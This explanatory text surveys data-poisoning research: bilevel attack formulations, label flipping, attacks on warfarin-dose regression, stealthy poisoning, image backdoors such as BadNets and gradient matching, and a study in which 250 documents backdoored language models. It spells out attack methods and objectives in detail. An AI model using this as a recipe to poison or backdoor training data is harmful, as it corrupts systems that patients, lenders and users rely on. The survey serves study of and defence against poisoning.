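The attacker wants to maximise the error of a model that somebody else will train to minimise its own loss. This makes poisoning an optimisation problem with two levels:

maximise W(θ*) over the false records D′, where θ* minimises L(D ∪ D′, θ)

D is the clean training data, L is the training loss, θ is the model's parameters, and W is the trained model's error on clean data. The attacker can choose only D′ and cannot set θ* directly.

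For the line, the slope formula solves the lower level, so the attacker can compare the options. Suppose x and y must lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker puts all twenty records at the same point. The point (1, 0) lowers the slope the most, by 0.049. To raise the slope, the attacker would set y = 1, but a large x then leaves the records close to the line, and a small x gives them little leverage. The best compromise is near x = 0.5, which raises the slope by only 0.013.

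Most models have no such formula, so attackers use gradients instead. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, did this for a type of classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Their attack works as follows:

1. Copy a real example from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the classifier on the clean data and this false example.
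3. Calculate how a small change in each feature of the false example would affect the classifier's error on separate validation data.
4. Change the features slightly in the direction that raises the error fastest, then return to step 2. Stop when the error no longer grows.

The third step is the difficult one, because the false example affects the error only through the trained parameters. The chain rule splits the calculation into how the example changes the parameters and how the parameters change the error. To calculate the first part, the attacker uses the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at its minimum. If the attacker changes the false example slightly, retraining must bring the gradient back to zero, and this condition determines how far the parameters move.

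For the line, the condition shows that moving one false record to the right changes the slope at the rate

(y − 2bx) / Σx²

where Σx² now includes the false records. For one of the twenty records at (1, 0), the rate is about −1.9/405, or −0.005. Moving the record further right would lower the slope even more, so only the limit on x stops the attacker.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they show in detail, one false image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The error was much lower before the search changed the mislabeled image, so most of the damage came from those changes. During the search, a 7 labeled "1" gradually came to look more like a 1.

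These conditions favoured the attacker, because a single image can have a lot of influence when there are 784 features and only 100 training images. The results also varied widely between runs. The attacker had to control the false image's label as well as its content. Biggio and colleagues point out that a spammer can send any message but cannot decide how recipients will label it.

A search of this kind can also stop at a point where every small change reduces the damage, even though a very different false record would do more. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, studied this problem on eight datasets. The attacker chose only the features of the false records, whose labels were fixed and split about evenly between the two classes. Adding false records equal to 5% of the clean ones lowered test accuracy by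 1.4 percentage points for breast cancer diagnosis, 13.2 points for detecting forged banknotes and 26.0 points for spam filtering. Accuracy in predicting the direction of the stock market fell by only about a point, but the clean model was right just 51% of the time and had little accuracy to lose.

Finding these attacks took less than a second on most of the datasets. Establishing how much harm the best possible attack could do was much harder, even with an hour of computing for each case, so the measured losses are not an upper limit. However, some of the false records could not exist, because the attacker could use fractional values for scores that are always whole numbers. Costa and colleagues suggest that false records may gain much of their influence from combinations of features that no real record has, but they did not test this.

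### What if the attacker can change only the labels?

Label flipping is a simpler attack that leaves the features alone. If the attacker picks labels at random, it can be surprisingly weak. Suppose that a case with certain features has a probability p of belonging to class A, and the attacker flips a share ε of all labels at random between two classes. The share of such cases that carry the label A is then

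ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 90% and ε is 20%, this share is 74%. As long as ε is below one half, the more common class stays more common, so the best rule does not change. A model trained on limited data can still lose accuracy, since the flips make the true pattern harder to find.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), how much accuracy a model lost to poisoning depended heavily on its type. Flipping 20% of the labels in a collection of handwritten digits reduced the accuracy of logistic regression by about 7 percentage points. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points at any rate tested.

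An attacker can do more harm by choosing carefully which labels to flip. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the model at every training step and controls some of the examples used in that step. The attacker ranks possible flips by how far each would turn the next update away from the direction that reduces the loss on clean data, then makes the highest-ranked flips, up to the number allowed. For logistic regression with ordinary gradient averaging, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other set of flips within that limit would turn that single update further.

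They tested the attack on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and they did noticeable harm even when they changed only 5% of the labels. An attacker can change 5% of all labels by controlling half of the examples and flipping a tenth of them, or by controlling 5% and flipping them all. The attacker with wider access usually did more damage, probably because a larger pool contains more labels that are especially harmful to flip.

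This attacker can change the flips at every step in response to the current model, which someone who corrupts a file once before training cannot do. The result is therefore most relevant to systems in which many participants keep supplying data or model updates during training.

In regression, an attacker can change the recorded numbers instead of swapping classes. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) studies an attacker who can alter the answers in real records, up to a fixed total. In the line example, reducing y by w in a record at x lowers the slope by xw/385. The attacker cannot create leverage this way but can choose the records that already have the most. If the attacker can reduce the y values by 20 in total, spreading this over the 100 records at x = 1 lowers the slope by 0.052, while spreading it over those at x = 0.1 lowers it by only 0.005.

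### Two attacks on warfarin doses

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots. Too much can cause bleeding and too little can allow clots to form, so researchers have built regression models that predict the right dose from a patient's characteristics and genes. In two studies, researchers poisoned models trained on the same collection of patient records and got very different results.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, extended the gradient attack to linear regression. Their attacker starts with real records and moves each answer to the opposite end of the allowed range, then adjusts the features and usually the answer as well. In one test, the model predicted patients' doses using LASSO, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With 20% poison, the predicted dose changed by at least 93.49% for three quarters of patients, at least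 139.31% for half and at least 358.89% for a tenth. The paper's summary gives 93.49% as an average, but the results table lists it as the 25th percentile.

The attack also worked at lower poisoning rates. At 8%, it changed the dose by about 75% or more for half of the patients. The attacker in these experiments knew the training data and the model, but attacks designed on a substitute dataset usually worked about as well.

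*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) describes a much weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the model and has only a smaller set of similar records. The attacker selects the records with the most extreme doses from this set, keeps their features, and replaces each dose with the value at the opposite end of the allowed range. The false records made up 2% of the data. One dishonest contributor could have added roughly that many, since the real data came from 59 contributors who supplied an average of 1.7% each.

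Müller and colleagues trained seven types of model. The median of the models' average errors rose by about 30%, from 8.49 to 11.07 milligrams a week. The number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose, meaning one within 20% of the dose they needed, fell by about 21%.

Müller and colleagues' attack keeps real features so that it can also mislead flexible models. Jagielski and colleagues had proposed a fast alternative to their own gradient attack. The alternative sets every feature to its minimum or maximum and the answer to the wrong extreme. It worked well against linear models, where records with such extreme features have high leverage. But few real records have such features, so a flexible model can fit the false records without changing its other predictions. When Müller and colleagues tried the alternative on neural networks with 10% poison, the mean squared error rose only from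 0.051 to 0.055. Their own attack gives wrong answers for features like those of real patients, so the model cannot fit both the false records and the real ones.

### Why did Huber regression hold up?

One of the seven models, Huber regression, was almost unaffected. Its average error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, and it gave slightly more patients an acceptable dose than before. Huber regression uses the same squared loss as least squares for small errors, but beyond a threshold the loss grows only in proportion to the error. This limits how much a very wrong answer can shift the model.

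In the line example, suppose the threshold is 0.1. Each false record at (1, 0) then affects the slope as if it missed the line by only 0.1, although it misses by almost 1. The slope falls to 0.995 instead of 0.951.

Huber regression limits the effect of a record's error but not that of its leverage. A false record at (1,000, 0) could pull on the slope with up to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, while the 1,000 clean records together could pull back with at most 55, so that one record would bring the slope almost to zero. This is an example of a classical result, cited in *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020), that corrupting both the features and the answer of a single record can have an unlimited effect on Huber regression.

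Müller and colleagues changed only the answers, so Huber regression was well suited to their attack. Jagielski and colleagues also chose the features. In one of their tests, on house prices, Huber regression had more than three times the mean squared error of the unprotected model. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1, so no single feature could take an extreme value. But after they converted categories to numbers, the data had 275 features, and a false record could still combine them in ways that gave it high leverage. This probably explains part of the difference between the two results, although the tests also used different data and poison rates.

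### Why do the warfarin results differ so much?

The two studies used the same source of patient records but differed in almost everything else.

| | Jagielski and colleagues | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 20% for the main result | 2% |
| What the attacker chose | Features and doses | Doses only |
| What the attacker knew | Training data and model | A smaller set of similar records |
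| What the study measured | Change from the clean model's dose | Error compared with the dose the patient needed |

The poison rate is the most obvious difference, but how the effect is measured matters too. If a patient needs 30 milligrams a week, and the clean model predicts 20 while the poisoned model predicts 40, the predicted dose has changed by 100%, yet the error is 10 milligrams in both cases. The same change in milligrams is also a larger percentage of a low dose. A tenth of the patients had an initial dose of 15.5 milligrams or less, so for them a change of 15.5 milligrams is at least 100%.

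Jagielski and colleagues also trained their model on a third of a 1,400-record sample, or about 470 records for 167 features. A model with so few records per feature is easier to distort. The studies do not show how much each of these differences contributed. For a hospital that pools data from many sources, the 2% result is the more realistic warning, because a single contributor could carry out that attack without knowing anything about the model. Neither study measured harm to patients, and doctors normally adjust warfarin doses after blood tests, which would correct some of the errors.

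### Can the attacker do damage without being noticed?

The most damaging false records are often the easiest to spot, and the attack fails if the defender finds them and discards the training set. A careful attacker may therefore prefer false records that each do less damage but look ordinary.

The original line example had no noise, so any false record would have stood out. If genuine values of y instead vary around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1, a record at (1, 0) is ten standard deviations below the line, and almost any check would find it. A record at (1, 0.9) is only one standard deviation below the line, as are many genuine records.

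Each record at (1, 0.9) has the same leverage as one at (1, 0) but a tenth of the error. To lower the slope to 0.951, the attacker needs about 376 false records instead of 20, which raises the poison rate from 2% to 27%. The increase is more than tenfold because each record moves the line closer to the false points, so the next record has less effect. No number of records at (1, 0.9) could push the slope below 0.9.

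Even these records might attract attention as a group, since the clean data have only 100 records at x = 1. The attacker could avoid this by spreading the false records over all values of x in the same proportions as the clean ones, and placing each false one 0.1 below the line. That would take about 530 false records, because many would have low leverage.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built this choice into the two-level problem. Their attacker maximises

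α·W − (1 − α)·R

where W is again the trained model's error on clean data and R is the risk of detection. To calculate R, they take the line that the clean data would give and draw two copies of it, one standard deviation of the noise above and below. They then multiply the loss of the false records measured from the upper line by their loss measured from the lower one. R is zero if all the false records lie on one of these two lines, as the records at (1, 0.9) do. With α = 1 the attacker ignores the risk, and lower values of α move the false records closer to the honest data.

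Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances, at poison rates of up to 45%. On models without any defence, stealthier attacks did less damage at the same poison rate. When the defender tried to remove suspicious records, the stealthier attacks could do more damage than the others. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences they tested made the model less accurate than it was with no defence, partly because they removed genuine records.

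The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Many attackers also cannot poison a large share of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that high poison rates are realistic when data come from sensors, because a company may buy thousands of identical devices, and an attacker who can break into one can break into the rest with little extra effort. High rates are much harder to reach for a fraudster who has to take out a real loan for every false record.

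A clean test set can still reveal the damage. In the line example, suppose the defender collects 100 new honest records at x = 1. Their average will be close to 1, with a standard error of 0.01, while the poisoned line predicts 0.951. The gap is about five standard errors, so the defender would notice it even if none of the false records looked suspicious.

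## How can training data be altered so that a model fails only on chosen cases?

A model's overall accuracy is almost useless for detecting a targeted attack or a backdoor, because a clean test set rarely contains the chosen case or the trigger. Even if the lender's 2,000 test loans included the fraudster's one planned application, an error on it would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, far less than the chance variation in a test of that size.

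### A spurious correlation made to order

The crooked broker in the earlier example adds loans whose amounts end in 37, each labeled "repaid". Suppose the lender uses logistic regression, which combines income, debts and so on into a score s and predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^−s). Let t be 1 if the amount ends in 37 and 0 otherwise, and let w be the weight that training gives to t. The full score is then s + wt. If every loan with the trigger has the label "repaid", the total loss falls as w rises, at the rate

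Σ 1/(1 + e^(s+w))

where the sum runs over only the loans with the trigger. For all other loans t is 0, so changing w does not affect their scores.

Suppose the broker's 100 loans look like bad risks, with s = −3, which means a 5% chance of repayment. At w = 0 each loan contributes 0.95 to the sum, so training raises w quickly. Once w reaches 6, these loans score +3, which means a 95% chance of repayment. So does any new applicant with s = −3 who asks for an amount ending in 37. Scores for applicants who ask for other amounts change only slightly, because the false loans also affect the other weights.

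Only counterexamples stop w from rising. If ten honest loans with s = −3 also ended in 37 and defaulted, w would stop rising when the predicted odds of repayment matched the data, at 10 to 1. With 100 such defaults, the odds would be even. A trigger therefore works best when it is rare in honest data.

Training learns the trigger for the same reason that it learned the lender's obsolete product code: the cue reliably predicts the label. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, make this argument about text. If an attacker inserts the meaningless word "mb" into favourable film reviews and labels them negative, "mb" becomes a sign of a negative review, much as "nobody" became a sign of contradiction in the sentence pairs. They measure the strength of such a link by

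z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1−p)/n)

where n is the number of examples containing the cue, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p is that label's share of the whole dataset. If borrowers repaid 80% of all loans but 100% of the 100 loans with the trigger, z is 5, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

### Stickers on stop signs

In the best-known backdoor experiment, reported in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added an image of a sticker, about the size of a Post-it note, to some of the training pictures of stop signs and relabelled those pictures "speed limit". They tried three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower.

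| Trigger | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The paper's introduction reports that accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. That is true for the square and flower backdoors, but the bomb backdoor lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points overall and by 12 points on speed-limit signs. Someone who knew a clean network's accuracy on each type of sign might have noticed the drop, but a customer who has only the backdoored network has nothing to compare it with.

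A sticker could also cause errors simply by covering part of a sign. In another version of the attack, the yellow square was meant to make the network misread any sign. The backdoored network was right about only 1.3% of signs with the square, compared with 82.0% for a network trained on clean data. The square itself therefore caused some errors, but the poisoned data caused most of them. Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons in the backdoored network that responded only when the trigger was present.

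They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. A trigger added by software can therefore carry over to a real object, but a single photograph doesn't show how reliably it would work in other light or from other angles.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues kept the network's early layers and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. When they started from a network without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

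Gu and colleagues assumed the attacker was a dishonest contractor who controls the whole training process, and so can do more than someone who only slips a few records into a dataset. They planted the backdoors with poisoned data, but in some related experiments on handwritten digits they also had to adjust the training settings.

### Label flipping and backdoors side by side

Backdoors do not require a deep network. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* also planted them in the same three simple models it used to test label flipping (see the previous section): logistic regression, a random forest and a linear support vector machine (SVM). The trigger was a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of an image, and the attacker labeled every image containing the square as a 0.

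The table shows the results for handwritten digits. Accuracy is measured on clean test images, and backdoor success is the share of digits other than 0 that the model classified as 0 when the square was added.

| Model (accuracy without poison) | Poison rate | Accuracy after label flipping | Accuracy after backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (90.05%) | 5% | 87.65% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
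| | 10% | 85.90% | 89.80% | 98.89% |
| | 20% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Linear SVM (84.00%) | 5% | 81.25% | 83.30% | 99.61% |
| | 10% | 80.45% | 84.15% | 99.56% |
| | 20% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Random forest (94.75%) | 5% | 94.20% | 94.80% | 100% |
| | 10% | 94.40% | 94.45% | 100% |
| | 20% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |

Flipping labels at random clearly lowered the accuracy of the two linear models. The backdoor changed their accuracy by at most 1.15 points, yet it succeeded almost every time. On pictures of clothing, backdoors lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points, for the linear SVM at a 20% poison rate, and their success rate was never below 96.67%.

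The random forest was the most accurate model and the least affected by flipped labels, but it was also the easiest to backdoor. This is probably because examples with randomly flipped labels have no feature in common, so their effects largely cancel out when the forest combines its trees. The images with the trigger all have the same white pixels in a normally dark corner, so a tree can separate them from the rest with a single split.

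The experiment was small, with 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images per dataset and one random seed, and its trigger was conspicuous. The study doesn't report how often the square makes an unpoisoned model predict 0. Since the backdoor almost always worked even at the lowest poison rate, the study also doesn't show how few false images would have been enough.

### Poison with correct labels

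Anyone looking through the *BadNets* training pictures could notice stop signs labeled as speed limits. A clean-label backdoor avoids this by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. But training then does little to teach the model the trigger, because the images' other features already predict the label. In the loan example, a planted loan that looks safe, with s = +3, adds only 0.05 to the sum that drives w upwards, a twentieth of what a bad-looking one adds.

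One solution is to distort the images slightly, so that their ordinary features are harder for the model to use and the trigger becomes the more useful cue. Attackers often needed a model of their own to calculate the distortion or the trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) works without one, using a pattern from a fixed formula that does not depend on the training data.

A targeted attack can also use correct labels, without any trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced a method called *feature collision*. It exploits the common practice of retraining only the last layer of a network that someone else has trained. The frozen earlier layers turn an image x into a list of numbers f(x), its features. To make the model mistake a particular fish t for a dog, the attacker starts from a picture b of a dog and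 looks for the image p that minimises

‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

The first term brings p's features close to those of the fish, the second keeps p's pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between them. An honest labeler will call p a dog because it looks like one.

The last layer then has to learn that an image with almost the same features as the fish is a dog. If it computes its score for "dog" as a weighted sum with weights v, then

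score(t) ≥ score(p) − ‖v‖ · ‖f(p) − f(t)‖

Suppose p scores 4, where any score above 0 means "dog", and the weights have a length ‖v‖ of 2. If the fish's features are less than 4/2 = 2 away from p's, the model must also call the fish a dog, even though the attacker hasn't changed the picture of the fish.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this with 1,099 targets, adding one poisoned image each time, and it always worked. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. But the conditions were ideal for the attacker, who knew the frozen network exactly. The last layer also had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit any labels, including that of the poisoned image. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

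The attack was much harder when training could change every layer. A single poisoned image failed because the network adjusted its early layers until the image's features again resembled those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. To keep the poisoned and target features close together, the researchers used 50 poisoned images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This made the network mistake a bird for a dog about 60% of the time. When the targets were aeroplanes and the poisoned images were frogs, the attack worked on 53% of random targets and on 70% of those the network had been least sure about. In these tests too, the network had already learned from clean data and was only being retrained.

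### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack designed to work on a network trained from scratch, when there are no fixed features to exploit. The method, *gradient matching*, imitates the effect of adding the target picture to the training data with the wrong label. The network would learn that label, but the mislabeled picture would be easy to spot. The attacker instead makes small changes to correctly labeled pictures so that training on them pushes the network's weights in the same direction.

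Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and g_p the summed gradient of the altered pictures with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A training step of size η that follows g_p changes the target's loss by about −η(g_t · g_p). If the gradients are aligned, each step that helps the network fit the altered pictures therefore also moves it towards the wrong answer for the target.

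The labels look right because the attacker can change each pixel only slightly, usually by at most 8 or 16 levels out of 255. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the pictures by at most 8 levels per pixel made a newly trained network misclassify the target 80% of the time. Preparing the altered pictures took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

The attacker in these experiments knew the network's architecture and had a trained copy, but did not know its starting weights or the order of the training data. The attacker matched the gradients at only one setting of the weights. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attack works if the gradients stay aligned throughout training. This is not guaranteed, but the average alignment stayed positive in a network they examined.

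Ordinary training practices can also interfere with the attack. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack always worked until the developer randomly shifted and flipped the training pictures, which cut its success rate to 32.5%. When the attacker planned for this, the rate rose to 91.25%. Against a commercial Google service whose network was unknown, with changes of up to 32 levels, the wrong label ranked first in only one of five runs, though it was among the top five answers every time.

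### Did the results hold up under common conditions?

Researchers had tested these attacks on different networks, with different limits on how much an image could change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first ran the attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then under common rules. In the second set of tests, they chose targets at random, limited changes to 8 levels per pixel and poisoned 1% of the training images.

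The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10. The convex polytope attack, which is related to feature collision, surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses poisoned images whose features are like those of images with the trigger, but the trigger never appears in the training data.

| Attack | Near-original conditions | Last layer trained, network known | Last layer trained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
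|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% |

Small changes to the original conditions weakened the attacks. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the developer used a more common training algorithm and randomly altered the training pictures. It fell to 7% when the target picture was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for. This matters for attacks on physical objects, which look slightly different in every picture. Some of the poisoned images were also unconvincing, including one of a cat distorted beyond recognition.

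These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because most of the attacks were not designed for the new conditions, and attackers can sometimes adapt, as gradient matching shows. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the data. Bullseye Polytope, another relative of feature collision, succeeded only 2.3% of the time against models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but 44% of the time on a dataset with more classes, where gradient matching reached 32%.

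Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to make a model misclassify each of 100 aeroplane pictures as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked in all eight trials for 58.67% of the picture-class pairs, but in less than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them.

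The attack tended to succeed more often on pictures that a clean network often got wrong during training. For aeroplanes, it succeeded 93.83% of the time on the 50 pictures that were hardest for clean networks to classify and 47.28% of the time on the 50 easiest. When the attack used feature collision and only the last layer was trained, the corresponding rates across all classes were 28.4% for the hardest pictures and 1.2% for the easiest. The pattern did not hold consistently on a dataset with 200 classes, perhaps because the networks had not learned that dataset well.

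Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets. This makes sense if the attacker needs one particular result, such as approval of an application that is already written. But an attacker who is free to choose the target will choose an easy one, so the higher success rates on easy targets are more relevant in that case.

### How far does the likeness to shortcuts go?

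Some shortcuts can serve as backdoors even though nobody planted them. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, point out that adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Another group found that adding antlers to pictures of other things made a network more likely to classify them as deer. Models that analyse program code can have similar weaknesses, which *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) traces to unpoisoned but biased training data.

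Khaddaj and colleagues also planted a natural-looking backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to predict "cat". They argue that nothing in the data alone distinguishes such a trigger from a genuine feature, so detecting one requires assumptions about the data or the attack.

Networks also learn backdoors in much the same way as accidental shortcuts. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that a simple side branch added to a network can capture much of a backdoor early in training, when networks also tend to pick up shortcuts. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few correctly labeled training images of one class. Networks learned to associate the pattern with that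 class from a handful of images among 50,000 or more. Their accuracy on normal test images hardly changed but dropped when the pattern was added, so a rare accidental cue can act like a backdoor trigger.

Most of the shortcuts in earlier sections were common, however, which makes them easier to find. If 5% of bird pictures have the wrong background, a clean test set of 2,000 bird pictures contains about 100 exceptions, enough for a subgroup test to reveal the problem. The broker's trigger may not appear in the lender's clean test set, leaving no such group to examine.

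The same gap affects remedies such as reweighting and group DRO, which need examples that break the correlation. The broker has supplied no defaulted loans ending in 37. Yang and colleagues make the same point about rare cues in general. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), however, suggests that methods for one problem could help with the other, though it notes that few studies have tested this.

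A tester who guessed the trigger could expose the backdoor by adding the trigger to clean test cases, just as researchers pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car. People can often guess natural cues, such as backgrounds or hospital markers, but an attacker has far more options. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 676 places for a 3 by 3 pixel square, and each square can be coloured black and white in 512 ways, which gives 346,112 possible triggers of this type alone.

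If the lender does find the trigger, the model can stop using it without losing accuracy on honest loans, which is often not possible with a natural shortcut. The digits 37 don't help predict whether an honest borrower will repay.

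## How many poisoned examples does an attack need?

An attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy has to outweigh the clean data, so the damage depends mainly on the poison rate. A backdoor's success can depend much more on the number of poisoned examples, almost regardless of the size of the training set. In a training set of a billion examples, a poison rate of 1% means ten million poisoned examples, whereas some backdoors seem to need only a few hundred.

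### General damage and the square of the poison rate

Halder and colleagues worked out how much harm a low poison rate does when the losses are smooth. Take a model with one parameter θ, and let θ₀ be the value that minimises the clean loss L_P. Near θ₀ the clean loss is shaped like a bowl:

L_P(θ) ≈ L_P(θ₀) + (h/2)(θ − θ₀)²

where h measures how sharply the bowl curves. Its slope is h(θ − θ₀), which is zero at the bottom. Let g be the slope of the loss on the poisoned data, L_Q, at θ₀. Training on the mixture stops where the two slopes, weighted by 1−ε and ε, cancel out. For small ε this happens at

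θ − θ₀ ≈ −εg/h

The parameter therefore shifts in proportion to ε. Putting this shift into the formula for the bowl gives the excess error on clean data:

ε²g²/(2h)

The error grows with ε² because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small step away raises the loss very little. Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters, provided the losses are smooth and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum.

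The earlier line through 1,000 clean records nearly follows this pattern. Twenty false records at (1, 0) lower its slope from 1 to 0.951, and 40 lower it to 0.906. The excess squared error on clean data rises about 3.6-fold, from 0.00094 to 0.0034. The factor is below 4 because the extra records do not quite double ε and because the formula becomes exact only as ε approaches 0.

Halving the poison rate cuts the damage by about three quarters. An attacker needs about 100 times as many false records to do the same general damage to a training set 100 times as large.

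The error on a single prediction, unlike the average error, grows roughly in proportion to ε. The line's prediction at x = 1 is too low by 0.049 with 20 false records and by 0.094 with 40. A low poison rate is therefore more useful to an attacker who wants to change one prediction than to one who wants to raise the average error.

### Why did language models depart from the square law?

Halder and colleagues also trained language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word (a *token*) in a text. The models had between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training time, using their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means better predictions. Its relative increase roughly followed

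Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

but the exponent a was generally not a whole number. It also varied with the size of the model and drifted during training.

The exponent makes a large difference at low poison rates. Cutting ε to a tenth of its value divides the damage by 100 if a is 2, by about 32 if a is 1.5, and by only 10 if a is 1.

The researchers analysed an exactly solvable regression model to explain how the square law can fail. Each record carries information about only one of many parameters, and a few records have extreme values. The learner clips these values at a threshold that depends on the poison rate. Lowering the threshold limits the influence of false records but also discards genuine information.

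When every parameter has plenty of clean records, those records dilute the poison. When each has only a handful, one false record can overwhelm a parameter, and the damage depends on how many parameters the poison reaches. For one distribution of extreme values, the damage with the best threshold is proportional to ε when clean records are plentiful and to the square root of ε when they are scarce.

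Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like this clipping in a language model. Some parameters, or combinations of them, have so little effect on the loss that training adjusts them very slowly. Longer training lets the model learn more from the clean data, but it also gives the poison more time to move these parameters. Suppose that the remaining clean error shrinks as T^−β with training time T, while the influence of the poison grows as T^γ. When the two effects balance, the exponent is

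a = 2β/(β + γ)

For example, a is 1.5 if β is three times γ. In a network with 168 million parameters, the researchers found evidence of the many slowly learned directions that this account requires. But the account also assumes that the models trained for about as long as the two effects take to balance, and the researchers could not control that time directly. They present the account as a hypothesis.

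### The experiment with 250 documents

Earlier studies of poisoning in large language models (LLMs) assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share is roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs that many.

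The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

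Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 test passages and compared the perplexity of its continuations with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 100 documents | 250 documents | 500 documents |
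|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | failed | worked | worked |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | failed | worked | worked |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | failed | worked | worked |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | failed | worked | worked |

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models. By then the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but about the same number of poisoned documents.

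The models in the table grew along with their training sets, so the table alone cannot show that adding clean text doesn't weaken the attack. A larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, which could offset the dilution. The runs with half and twice the usual text are more informative because they varied the amount of clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. The attack was about equally effective across those runs.

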